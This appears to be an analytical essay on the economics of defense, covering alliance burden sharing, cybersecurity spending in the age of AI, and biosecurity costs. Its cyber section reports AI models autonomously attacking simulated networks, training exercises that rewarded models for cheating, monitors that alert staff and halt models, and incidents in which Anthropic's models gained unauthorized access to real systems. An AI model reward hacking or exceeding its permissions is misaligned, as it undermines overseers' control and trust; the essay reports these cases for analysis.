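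Once they are allies, the small country has its own output of 100 plus 20 units of free protection. It wants a tenth of this total, or 12 units, as defense. It already has 20, so it spends nothing. The large country gets nothing free, so it still spends 20. It has two thirds of the alliance's output but pays for all the defense. If the two pooled their money and counted the benefits to both, they would spend 30.

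The large country is no worse off than it was alone, but the small one gets all the gains from the alliance. The large country's military burden is now 10 percent and the small country's is zero, so the small country can grow faster if it invests what it saves.

Allies of equal size also spend too little. If each has an output of 100, each spends about 5.3, for a total of 10.5, although a total of 20 would be best for them. A small difference in size makes their spending very uneven. If one ally's output is 105 instead of 100, it spends 7.9 and the other spends 2.9.

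The lecture notes *Burden Sharing in Alliances* present the same temptation as a simple game. Suppose it costs 10 to defend a region, and a safe region is worth 8 to each of two countries. If they split the cost, each gains 3. But if one country defends the region alone, it loses 2 while its ally gains 8, so neither defends it. A larger country for which a safe region is worth 12 would defend it alone and still gain 2.

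Olson and Zeckhauser describe an important exception. In a major war, or when people feel extremely unsafe, a country may not cut its own spending when its ally provides more. Britain kept up its war effort from 1941 to 1944 while American forces grew. Countries also buy forces for purposes their allies don't share. In 1964, Portugal had one of the poorest and smallest economies in NATO but the second-heaviest burden, at 7.7 percent, because it was fighting to keep its African colonies.

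### NATO before and after the 5 percent pledge

The theory fits NATO in 1964 fairly well. By Olson and Zeckhauser's figures, the United States accounted for 60 percent of the 14 listed members' output and 71 percent of their defense spending. As a share of output, it spent about 1.6 times as much on defense as the other members combined.

The imbalance was larger fifty years later. In 2014, when the allies set a target of 2 percent of output, the European members and Canada together spent 1.40 percent, according to Euronews, while the United States spent about 3.7 percent. The Europeans and Canada spent 1.99 percent in 2024 and an estimated 2.27 percent in 2025.

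At a summit in June 2025, the allies pledged to spend 5 percent of output by 2035. The first 3.5 percent is for core defense, such as troops and weapons, and the other 1.5 percent is for related measures, such as cybersecurity and bridges that can carry heavy military vehicles (Al-Monitor 2026). Only Poland, Lithuania and Latvia spent more than 3.5 percent in 2025.

The European members and Canada raised their defense spending by 20 percent in real terms that year. Airforce Technology (2026) reports that the United States now has 52 percent of the alliance's output and accounts for 60 percent of its defense spending. The United States spent 3.19 percent of its output on defense, still about 1.4 times the share spent by the other members. Six European allies spent a larger share than the United States, according to DW. They were Poland, Lithuania, Latvia, Estonia, Denmark and Norway, most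 of them close to Russia.

For twelve NATO members that appear in both Olson and Zeckhauser's figures and SIPRI's, the rank correlation between the size of the economy and the defense burden fell from 0.65 in 1964 to about −0.2 in 2025. (A value of 1 would mean that larger economies always had heavier burdens.) The United States still pays more than its proportional share, but size is no longer a good predictor of the other members' burdens.

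It is too early to credit the pledge with much of this. Spending was already rising before the 2025 summit, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine and doubts about American protection are both plausible causes. The two-ally example shows how doubt alone could raise spending. If the small country thinks it can count on only 5 of its ally's 20 units, it will want 10.5 units in all and buy 5.5 of its own.

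Some of the increase may also be due to accounting. NATO reports that every member reached 2 percent in 2025, but by SIPRI's method only 23 of the 32 did. SIPRI also says that NATO has given little guidance on what counts toward the 1.5 percent for related measures, and that Italy has reportedly tried to include the cost of a bridge to Sicily. NATO's official figures don't cover this part of the pledge, according to ICDS (2026), an Estonian think tank.

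The 60 percent figure overstates how much the United States spends to protect its European allies, because American defense budgets cover forces in the Pacific as well as in Europe. Budgets understate the contribution of a country with a conscript army, because they record what the government pays its conscripts rather than what they could have earned elsewhere.

### Did protected states gain on their protector?

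Japan and West Germany are the usual examples of countries that grew rich under American protection. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that Japan's output was 11 percent of American output in 1950, 35 percent in 1973 and 40 percent in 1990. The combined output of East and West Germany rose from 18 percent to 27 percent and then fell to 22 percent over the same period.

Japan's lighter military burden could have caused only a small part of its faster growth. From 1950 to 1973 Japan grew about 5 percentage points a year faster than the United States, and its burden was roughly 8 points lighter. If Japan had invested everything it saved at a 10 percent return, this would have added 0.8 points a year to its growth, about a sixth of the difference. A 20 percent return would have accounted for about a third. West Germany saved less than Japan, since its burden in 1964 was 5.5 percent,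 compared with 9.0 percent for the United States.

Their growth has other good explanations. Both countries had skilled workforces and were rebuilding after a devastating war, and both could adopt technology that American firms had developed. Millions of people moved from farms to more productive jobs in factories. Households saved a great deal, and exporters could sell to the large American market. Protection may have made some of this possible, since investors are more willing to build factories in a country they don't expect an enemy to invade. That benefit would not appear in a comparison of military budgets.

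Other countries' records make the light burdens look less important. South Korea and Taiwan had much heavier burdens than Japan during the Cold War but also grew very quickly. Japan kept its burden near 1 percent after 1990, yet its growth slowed sharply. At market exchange rates, its economy was more than 70 percent as large as America's in 1995 and, judging by SIPRI's figures, about 14 percent as large in 2025. A weaker yen accounts for part of this fall, but a light burden did not prevent it.

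Eleven of the NATO allies in Olson and Zeckhauser's figures also appear in SIPRI's list of large spenders. At market exchange rates, their combined output was about 66 percent of America's in 1964 and about 71 percent in 2025. Turkey's growth accounts for most of the increase. Germany's output was about 16 percent of America's in both years, even though the later figure includes the former East Germany. If the burden gap averaged 2 percentage points over those 61 years and the allies invested everything they saved at a 10 percent return, their output should have reached about 75 percent of America's. Exchange rates alone can move the total by more than the difference, so the comparison can't confirm or rule out an effect of that size, but it does rule out a large shift in resources from the United States to its allies.

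The protector may also gain influence that output does not measure. In 2025 Trump called on Taiwan, which relies on American support against China, to raise its military spending to 10 percent of output. Taiwan's government pledged to move toward 5 percent by 2030, more than twice its current burden.

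## Whether AI makes computer security cheaper or dearer

Companies, hospitals and households have to protect their computers as well as their buildings. Suppose a hospital's scanners run on a program with a flaw that could let an intruder in. Somebody has to find the flaw, the program's maintainers have to write a fix, or *patch*, and the hospital has to install it on every scanner. Its staff also have to watch for intruders and, if one gets in, restore the lost records and care for patients without them in the meantime.

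AI has made it much cheaper to find flaws and somewhat cheaper to fix them. Installing patches, watching for intruders and recovering from attacks still depend heavily on people and old equipment. Attackers can use AI too, so a hospital's total security bill could rise even if every part of its defense became cheaper. In this section, adequate defense means holding losses to a level the defender accepts, since few organizations could afford to stop every attack.

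### How much security is worth buying

In 2002 Gordon and Loeb, in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out how much a firm should spend to protect a set of information. Let v be the chance of a breach if the firm adds no security, and L the loss a breach would cause. If the firm spends z on security, the chance falls to S(z, v). The firm should choose the z that maximizes

[v − S(z, v)] × L − z

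which is the expected loss that security prevents, minus its cost. It should stop spending when another dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected loss.

One simple formula that fits their assumptions is S = v/(1 + z/c), where c is the spending that halves the chance of a breach. The best budget is then √(c × v × L) − c. A firm with a 25 percent chance of a $4 million breach has an expected loss of $1 million. If halving the chance costs $250,000, the firm should spend $250,000. Its expected loss would still be $500,000, but spending another $250,000 would reduce that by only $167,000.

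Gordon and Loeb found that, for the two families of formulas they studied, a firm's best security budget is never more than 1/e, or about 37 percent, of the loss it would expect without security. Mathematicians have since extended the result to a wider range of formulas.

The limit depends on the first dollars spent on security preventing the most loss. Without that condition, the best budget can approach 100 percent of the expected loss. Suppose the hospital's old scanners cannot accept patches, and replacing them all would cost $900,000 and prevent an expected loss of $1 million. Replacing half of them would prevent no loss, because an intruder could use the other half. The hospital should then spend the full $900,000, which is 90 percent of its expected loss.

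The model also includes only the firm's own losses. A hospital that also weighed the harm to its patients would spend more, and so would a firm that a single breach could bankrupt. The model treats the chance of an attack as fixed, although attackers may switch to a firm once its neighbors are better protected.

The same formula can show what AI might do to a firm's bill:

| Situation | Expected loss without security | Cost of halving the chance of a breach | Best budget | Expected loss that remains | Total bill |
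|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $1 million | $250,000 | $250,000 | $500,000 | $750,000 |
| Security four times cheaper | $1 million | $62,500 | $187,500 | $250,000 | $437,500 |
| Expected loss four times higher | $4 million | $250,000 | $750,000 | $1 million | $1.75 million |
| Both | $4 million | $62,500 | $437,500 | $500,000 | $937,500 |

Equal changes on the two sides do not cancel out. To bring its losses back to $500,000, the firm has to cut the chance of a breach to an eighth instead of a half, which takes seven times as much security. Each unit of security costs a quarter as much as before, so the firm's budget rises by 75 percent.

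A security budget can also rise because security has become cheaper. If halving the chance of a breach cost $1 million, the firm in the first row should spend nothing, because no security would be worth its price. If the price fell to $250,000, the firm's budget would rise to $250,000 and the firm would be better off. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) cautions against reading too much into comparisons of defensive and offensive spending, since attacks can be expensive too and estimates of both costs vary widely.

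### Finding flaws

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a two-year contest for AI systems that find and fix flaws without human help. In the final, in August 2025, seven teams' systems searched 54 million lines of real software in which the organizers had planted 63 flaws. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems together found 54 of these flaws (86 percent) and patched 43. Patches took an average of 45 minutes. In the semifinal a year earlier, the systems had found 37 percent of the planted flaws. The finalists also found 18 real flaws that were already in the software.

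DARPA put the average cost at $152 per task, but a "task" could be any result that scored points, and several teams could score on the same flaw. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives total spending on computing and AI models as $359,000. That is about $8,300 for each planted flaw that at least one system patched, though the seven teams duplicated much of each other's work. The teams also patched 11 real flaws in Java programs but none in C programs.

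After the final, DARPA offered another $1.4 million in prizes for securing software that people actually use. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the teams had found 83 flaws by March 2026. If DARPA paid out all the money, each flaw cost it about $17,000, over a hundred times the contest's price per task, but the teams also had to work with the software's maintainers.

In April 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, gave about 50 partners early access to Claude Mythos Preview. It hoped they could secure important software before attackers had a model as capable. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within about a month the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Several partners said they were finding flaws over ten times faster than before.

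Anthropic also used the model to search more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as high or critical in severity. Security researchers, most of them from outside firms, checked 1,752 of these. About 91 percent were real, but only 62 percent were as serious as the model had estimated.

Anthropic sells Claude Mythos Preview, so outside evidence is useful. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 20 to 30 security flaws a month in 2025. Its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that it fixed 423 in April 2026, at least 271 of them found by Mythos Preview. One flaw was 20 years old. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, counts the serious flaws on public record for 21 large organizations. The number was 142 percent above its 2025 level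 in April and 262 percent above in May.

These increases don't show how much better the new model was than earlier ones. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for its models, and Epoch AI points out that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. Results from curl, a widely used program for transferring data, support this explanation. Its maintainers had already searched it with several AI tools, and Mythos Preview found just one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

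Either explanation means that finding flaws has become cheaper, since a few years ago no budget could have bought this many expert searches in a month. Epoch AI thinks the new model's main advantage in this work is fewer false alarms, which saves time for the people who check its findings.

### Fixing flaws and installing the fixes

Until recently, AI often made software maintainers' work harder. Even a well-meaning person could use a chatbot to produce a plausible but mistaken report of a flaw in moments, while a maintainer needed much longer to rule it out. Mozilla says this changed within a few months, as models improved and engineers learned to have the models test their own findings.

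Real flaws also take time to fix. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort, and the company describes long days of work. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had reported 530 high or critical flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. Its public count for all severities showed 97 patches for 1,596 reported flaws (reproduced in Openwall, 2026). Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

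Anthropic gives several reasons for the low numbers. Maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and most of that time had not yet passed. Some had probably written patches without announcing them. But Anthropic also concedes that it was adding work for people who already had too much to do. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) found something "fishy" in the data and objected that the company would not release the details.

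Companies that fix their own code have moved faster than open-source maintainers. In three weeks, customers of an Anthropic security tool patched over 2,100 flaws with a less capable model. Anthropic says this is partly because many open-source maintainers are volunteers who have to coordinate their work with others.

A patch protects nobody until users install it. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*, an official at the American government's health research agency said in 2025 that patching takes an average of 491 days in health care and 60 to 90 days in other sectors. If writing the patch took two weeks of the 491 days, writing it in 45 minutes instead would shorten the wait by about 3 percent.

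*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes power systems and other infrastructure where flaws go unfixed for years or decades. Some of these systems cannot be shut down for an update, some depend on old software to work with other equipment, and some run programs whose makers have gone out of business. AI can find flaws in these systems without making the systems easier to replace.

Cheaper discovery of security flaws may even raise the cost of installing patches. The security company Palo Alto Networks put more than five times its usual number of patches into one release. A hospital that has to test each patch on its own equipment will have more work, although it will be safer once it finishes.

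Early access therefore helps defenders most when they can patch quickly. If defenders have a model six months before attackers do, they have enough time for a patch that takes 90 days to reach users, but not for one that takes 491 days.

Redesigning software can reduce the number of patches it needs. Mozilla redesigned part of Firefox to block a whole type of attack instead of fixing each flaw separately. Mythos Preview later tried this type of attack many times and failed. A redesign costs more at first, but it can protect against flaws that nobody has found yet.

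### Watching for intruders and recovering

AI can also help spot intruders. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview helped a bank detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone broke into a customer's email account. OpenAI has monitors that should alert its security staff within 30 minutes when one of its models does something worrying. Fortune (2026) reports that the model's work stops automatically if the staff can't resolve the alert in that time.

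Such alerts still take up people's time. If a monitor wrongly flags one action in 10,000 and a company's software takes a million actions a day, staff have to check 100 false alarms a day. If they are tired or hurried, they may dismiss real warnings. In a related case, Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed an automated monitor's warnings about flawed training exercises as false alarms and left the exercises in use.

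Researchers have tested AI's ability to attack computer systems much more than its ability to defend them. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests of models' skill in computer security, and only one was explicitly about defense.

Recovery is even harder to hand over to a model. AI might help staff work out what an intruder changed, but a hospital still needs backup copies of its records, spare machines and enough nurses to work without computers. It has to pay for these in advance, even if no attack ever comes.

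### What attackers can do with the same models

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimates the length of the longest attack tasks that AI can complete on its own 80 percent of the time. It measures length by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The length would nearly triple in a year at the first rate and grow almost sixfold at the second.

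Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI could no longer measure how much better with this test, because its longest task takes an expert only 12 hours and Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks every time. The lengths of these six tasks are also uncertain, because AISI had few measurements of how long people need for them.

In a more realistic AISI test, a model that already has access to a simulated company network must take it over in 32 steps. AISI estimates that this would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. In May a newer version finished in 6 of 10, and also finished a second simulation, focused on industrial equipment, in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished the company network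 test in 3 of 10.

Nobody was defending these networks, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The results therefore show that AI can attack a small, poorly protected network, but not how much a defender gains by watching for intruders. AISI plans to add active defenses to its tests.

Epoch AI reports a clearer advance in building attacks from known flaws than in finding new ones. It estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months (plausibly 3 to 13) ahead of the earlier trend in tests that mostly measure this skill. Defenders can use the skill to check that a flaw is real, but attackers can use it to exploit known flaws that users have not yet patched.

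In September 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, the highest level on the company's own risk scale and one that no earlier OpenAI model had reached. The classification is OpenAI's judgment of what the model could do, so it doesn't measure how often attackers will succeed or how much damage they will cause.

The tests and flaw counts don't show whether the total cost of computer security has risen, because none of them measures a change in what organizations lose to attackers or spend on security. AISI measured what models can do, DARPA measured costs in a contest, and Anthropic and Mozilla counted flaws and patches. The patching times for hospitals and other sectors date from 2025, so they don't show whether patching has become faster since Mythos Preview.

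### Will the flaws run out?

A program has only so many flaws, which could eventually favor the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, modeled a race to find them. A flaw that an attacker knows about and the defender doesn't is a *zero-day*. If a program has N flaws, the attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, the expected number of zero-days is

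A × (N − D)/N

as long as neither side has found them all. The table shows what happens in a program with 100 flaws when both sides search equally hard. The last column gives the number of flaws an attacker has to find, on average, to get one zero-day.

| Flaws each side finds | Zero-days the attacker has | Finds needed for one zero-day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1.1 |
| 50 | 25 | 2 |
| 90 | 9 | 10 |
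| 99 | 1 | 100 |
| 100 | 0 | Not possible |

At first, the attacker and defender mostly find different flaws, so more searching gives the attacker more zero-days. Once the defender has found more than half of the flaws, fewer are left for the attacker alone to find. Better tools for both sides could therefore help the attacker at first and the defender later.

Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern for an army guarding a border. When both armies are small, an attacker can break through gaps in the defense, but these gaps disappear once both armies are large enough. They doubt that the pattern holds for missile defense, because interceptors can miss and a very large number of them would get in one another's way.

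Their model of computer security assumes that the program gains no new flaws during the race, that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, and that the number of flaws each side finds grows in proportion to its effort until no flaws are left. It also assumes that a flaw becomes harmless as soon as the defender finds it.

Mozilla agrees that flaws can run out, writing that "the defects are finite" in a passage quoted in The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. It expects defenders to be able to find them all, but in May it was still finding more. Curl looks closer to running out of flaws, but only those that the tools its maintainers have tried can find. Mythos Preview found over ten times as many flaws in one version of Firefox as an older model had found in a version released shortly before. A program that looks clean today may therefore need another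 search whenever a better model appears.

New code also brings new flaws. Suppose a program gains 10 flaws a month and its maintainers find and fix a tenth of the existing ones each month. The number of flaws will settle at 100. If better tools let them fix half each month, it will settle at 20, but if developers also start writing code twice as fast, with as many flaws per line, it will settle at 40. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defenders to gain a decisive advantage only if they can find most flaws faster than new ones appear. Mozilla plans to have AI check each change to Firefox as its developers make it, which would remove some flaws before they reach users.

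If the two sides use similar AI models, they will probably find many of the same flaws. This overlap helps the defender in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, because a flaw both sides know about is not a zero-day. Some evidence for it comes from AISLE, a security startup, which claims that even small, freely available AI models can recognize several of the flaws Anthropic used to show what Mythos Preview could do.

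The least realistic assumption is that a flaw is harmless once the defender finds it. Suppose each side has found 90 of a program's 100 flaws. If the defender has fixed all of its 90, the attacker has 9 it can use. If the defender has fixed only 14 percent of them, about the proportion of serious open-source flaws that maintainers had patched by late May, the attacker has about 79. Overlap between the two sides' discoveries then hardly helps, because the attacker could still use about 77 flaws even if both had found the same 90. The 14 percent was an early figure that should rise as maintainers catch up, but the example shows why faster discovery alone doesn't take a defender past the dangerous middle of the table.

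*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which is about organizations slow to adopt new technology, adds that the model's later stage arrives only if defenders invest. A large software company may soon have few flaws left, while a small hospital using its old products remains easy to attack.

### What security has cost AI developers

AI developers have recently had to move staff from making products to protecting them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an effort that began in early April, when the security team decided that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defenses. Well-resourced attackers had more reason to steal Anthropic's newest model, and the company was running many more AI agents inside its own systems. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and some researchers left model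 training for a time. Product teams paused most new features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work.

In the same month, Anthropic stopped changing the exercises it uses to train its models and spent about four weeks rebuilding the system that runs them. It found problems in more than 10 percent of the exercises, including some that rewarded a model for cheating. This work delayed training, but it may also have produced better models, so not all of the delay should be counted as time spent on security.

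Another pause followed in the summer. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained access to real computer systems without permission during security tests. It stopped outside tests of its unreleased models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks, with some still on hold at the end of August. Anthropic told Axios that it used the time to add live monitoring and strengthen the closed environments in which it runs its models (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). OpenAI said in August that it had also paused part of its latest models' training for two weeks.

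Even a short pause can matter when progress is fast. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, a developer that makes no progress for two weeks will have models whose tasks are about 7 percent shorter than they would have been, or about 14 percent shorter after a full month. The real losses were probably smaller, because both companies kept working on other things. Anthropic released a successor to Mythos Preview in June, two months after it began moving engineers.

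The companies' accounts do not show whether less careful rivals gained from these pauses. A rival that kept its engineers on new features might have won customers or narrowed a gap in ability, but a new model or a lower price could have had the same effect. Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some training in the summer, which would have limited how much either could gain on the other.

A careless developer may only be putting off the cost. Anthropic says it relied largely on a single layer of protection in its tests and had to stop the tests when that layer failed. A rival that takes the same risk saves money until it has an incident, and keeps the savings if it never has one or if other people bear the damage.

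Anthropic wants the industry to adopt a "lawful, verifiable, effective" way to coordinate its pace. An equal slowdown would leave developers' shares unchanged, but a developer that expects to gain from its rivals' caution has little reason to agree. Verification would also have to catch any developer that agreed but did not slow down.

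## Whether AI makes physical and biological defense cheaper or dearer

AI could make a country much richer and still increase the share of output it spends on defense. That share falls only if AI raises output faster than it raises the cost of adequate defense. Suppose a country produces 1,000 units a year and spends 30 of them, or 3 percent, on defense. If AI triples output and doubles the cost of adequate defense, the share falls to 2 percent. If that cost rises fivefold instead, the share rises to 5 percent, though the country has 2,850 units left for other uses, up from 970.

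Adequate defense against biological threats here means keeping losses to a level people accept, because deterrence can't prevent a laboratory accident or stop someone who wants to do harm whatever the consequences. Against physical force, adequate defense can also mean making attack unprofitable.

### How one outbreak can make everyone spend

A contagious disease, unlike a bomb, can spread beyond the people it was aimed at. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that this favors attackers, because a germ copies itself and does more damage while defenders work on a cure. A government that doesn't know where an outbreak will start also has to watch for one everywhere, just as the farmers needed a guard post at each of their twenty granaries.

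Precautions can stop an outbreak without preventing every infection. If each infected person would normally infect three others, and precautions prevent more than two thirds of those infections, each person infects fewer than one other on average and the outbreak shrinks. In general, if each person would infect R others, precautions have to prevent more than 1 − 1/R of the infections.

Several weak precautions can together stop a disease from spreading. If clean air, masks and staying home when ill each prevent 40 percent of the infections that would otherwise happen, only 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 percent, still happen. That reduction is enough to stop a disease with an R (the average number of people each infected person infects) as high as 4.6.

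Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, imagines such a defense in *d/acc* (2025). In his story, set in 2042, air filters already slow the spread of disease, and people carry pocket testers that can detect a new virus within a day of its identification. Sixty percent of people follow simple advice about masks and staying home, and the outbreak is over in two months. The story illustrates how a defense could work before anyone had a cure.

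Clean air and masks also work against many airborne diseases, so a second attacker would not double their cost. A vaccine usually protects against only one disease or a few related ones, so relying on vaccines alone could become more expensive with each new threat.

### What biological defense costs

Published cost estimates cover different parts of biological defense. Medical Xpress (2016) reported an international commission's estimate for better prevention, detection and preparedness, with most of the money going to public health systems in poorer countries. McKinsey's *Not the last pandemic* priced a broader program that also includes hospitals that can handle a surge of patients and faster research on vaccines and treatments. Higgins, in *Scientists have estimated the cost of stopping 11 diseases*, gives the minimum cost of developing at least one vaccine for each of the 11 diseases.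 A thread by Bridget Williams cites a White House figure for prototype vaccines, which would give researchers a head start on any new virus from the same family.

| What the money buys | Estimated cost | Compared with output |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention, detection and preparedness (2016 commission) | $4.5 billion a year | 0.004% of world output |
| A broader preparedness program (McKinsey) | $5 per person a year, or about $41 billion | 0.04% of world output |
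| Vaccines for 11 diseases (Higgins) | $2.8–3.7 billion, once | 0.003% of one year's world output |
| Prototype vaccines for key families of viruses (Williams) | $20 billion, once | 0.07% of one year's American output |

Even the McKinsey program would cost only about a seventieth of world military spending. The commission estimated the expected loss from pandemics at more than $60 billion a year, so the program would pay for itself if it prevented about two thirds of that loss. If AI doubled the expected loss, the program would need to prevent only about one third of it.

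None of these estimates includes clean air in every building. Far-UVC is a type of ultraviolet light that kills germs in occupied rooms. Rethink Priorities, a research group, says it may be the most effective way to reduce the risk of a biological catastrophe. The group says the lamps are still too expensive to install everywhere but could become much cheaper.

Suppose a lamp cost $1,000, lasted five years and protected five people. It would cost $40 per person a year, or about 0.3 percent of world output if everyone were protected. That $40 would be about 0.05 percent of output per person in the United States, but 4 percent in a country that produces $1,000 per person. Rich countries might have good reason to help pay for it, since an outbreak in a poor country can reach them too.

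Clean air would have benefits even without an attack. If it prevented enough colds and flu to save each person $50 a year in lost work and medical bills, the $40 lamp would more than pay for itself. Biological defense may therefore add less than its full price to the defense burden, whereas fences and interceptors are rarely useful in peacetime.

Humans would still have to pay for biological defense, while an AI rival would not, because machines can't catch diseases. By the earlier growth formula, if humans started with a 99 percent share and a biological defense burden of 5 percent, and the AI spent nothing on defense, a millionfold expansion would reduce the human share only to about 98 percent. If this defense failed, humans could lose far more than they spend on it each year.

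Governments often spend less than experts recommend. Williams reports that Congress approved $2 billion for all pandemic preparedness, a tenth of what the White House suggested for prototype vaccines alone. Britain plans a £1 billion biosecurity center in Surrey, but Ngày Nay's *Chính phủ Anh đầu tư 1 tỷ bảng xây dựng trung tâm* reports that it isn't due to operate until 2033–34.

### Whether AI helps beginners in the laboratory

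These estimates could be too low if AI lets many more people make dangerous germs. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial, run from June to August 2025, of how much AI helps people with little laboratory experience. The trial randomly assigned 153 volunteers to two groups. Both could use the internet, and one could also use the leading AI models of the time without companies' usual safety filters.

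Volunteers worked alone for eight weeks on tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

Too few people in either group finished for the trial to show that AI was useless. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the much lower rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

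People with AI got further on average, even though they weren't more likely to finish. When the researchers combined the results of all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned.

Volunteers with AI found it less helpful as the weeks passed, and both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource. A video may teach some laboratory skills better than written advice. The volunteers had a fully equipped laboratory and did each task separately, so even those who succeeded did not show that they could do the whole job by themselves.

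The models in this trial are well over a year old. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) examined the volunteers' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given bad advice. For one task, the original count suggested that about a fifth of the people with a seemingly workable plan had succeeded. The new analysis found that many of those plans could not have worked, and that up to 41 percent of the people whose plans could have worked had succeeded. People who got the plan right may also have been more skilled, so better advice would not necessarily give everyone else the same success rate.

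According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. A new trial might therefore find a larger effect, but testing a model's answers doesn't show how well beginners would use them in a laboratory.

The world might be able to afford a small increase in the number of capable attackers, but not a large one. Suppose an attack would cost a tenth of the world's annual output and has a 1 percent chance of happening each year. The expected loss is then 0.1 percent of output a year. If AI multiplied the chance by 1.4, the expected loss would rise to 0.14 percent. If AI multiplied it by 20, the loss would rise to 2 percent, nearly as much as the world spends on its armed forces.

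Stopping attackers from getting help or materials may be cheaper than protecting everyone from what they might make. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that RAND, an American research organization, recommends several layers of safeguards because no single one is enough. These safeguards include limits on access to AI models, screening of ingredients, and ways to detect misuse.

### Whether AI helps defenders as much

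Defenders can use AI in biology too. In autumn 2026 Britain announced an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money. The lab will begin with early detection of new threats and faster development of vaccines and treatments, according to the government's description in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million more, mostly as credits for their models. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* adds that another £65 million will go to biological surveillance and medical countermeasures. The £165 million of public money is less than 0.01 percent of Britain's annual output.

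Early detection can save a great deal. If cases double every week, spotting an outbreak four weeks sooner means a sixteenth as many people are infected when the response begins.

AI may speed up vaccine development less than it does computer-based research. A report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, described in Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, found that researchers use AI a lot but that it helps them less in the laboratory. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* notes that laboratory work involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations.

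*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon 2026) tested whether AI agents could choose the next experiment in 20 real projects in drug discovery and genomics. Each agent saw the records the scientists had at the time, and the researchers compared its plan with the laboratory's decision. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41 percent of the criteria. Results with one-sentence hints suggested that the agents often had the knowledge they needed but didn't apply it. The test is small, comes from a company and treats the laboratory's decision as the right answer, although another experiment might sometimes have been as good.

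If laboratory work remains difficult, it will slow both attackers and defenders. Defenders have far more trained scientists, but they also have to test a vaccine for safety, manufacture it and deliver it to millions of people. AI could therefore shorten an attacker's work by a larger fraction than a defender's, even if it helped both equally with research.

### Machines in place of soldiers and guards

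Much of the cost of physical protection is labor. Keeping one guard on duty day and night takes 168 hours of work a week, or more than four full-time workers. At $20 an hour, this costs about $175,000 a year. A machine that did the same job for $35,000 a year would cut that cost by 80 percent. About 3.4 percent of American workers are guards, police, soldiers or others who do such work, by the narrower count in the earlier section on military burdens. Replacing half of them with machines would free up to 1.7 percent of the labor force for other jobs.

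Machines would also make aggression less risky for the aggressor. A thief who sends a machine doesn't risk being shot, and a government that sends machines to war has fewer casualties to justify to voters. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that countries' power has historically depended on wealth and population, but that AI turns capital into labor, so power may come to depend on how many advanced chips a country has. A small country with enough chips and factories might then field a larger force than a populous neighbor.

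Automation's effect on the defense burden depends on what else AI makes more productive. In the earlier model of a defender who builds a wall, preventing all attacks takes a fraction t/(1 + t) of the defender's resources, where t is the effectiveness of attack. The table starts with t at 0.5 and shows what happens if AI makes different activities four times as productive.

| What becomes four times as productive | Burden of preventing all attacks |
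|---|---|
| Nothing | 33% |
| Defense | 11% |
| Attack | 67% |
| Defense and attack | 33% |
| The defender's ordinary work | 67% |
| The defender's ordinary work and defense | 33% |

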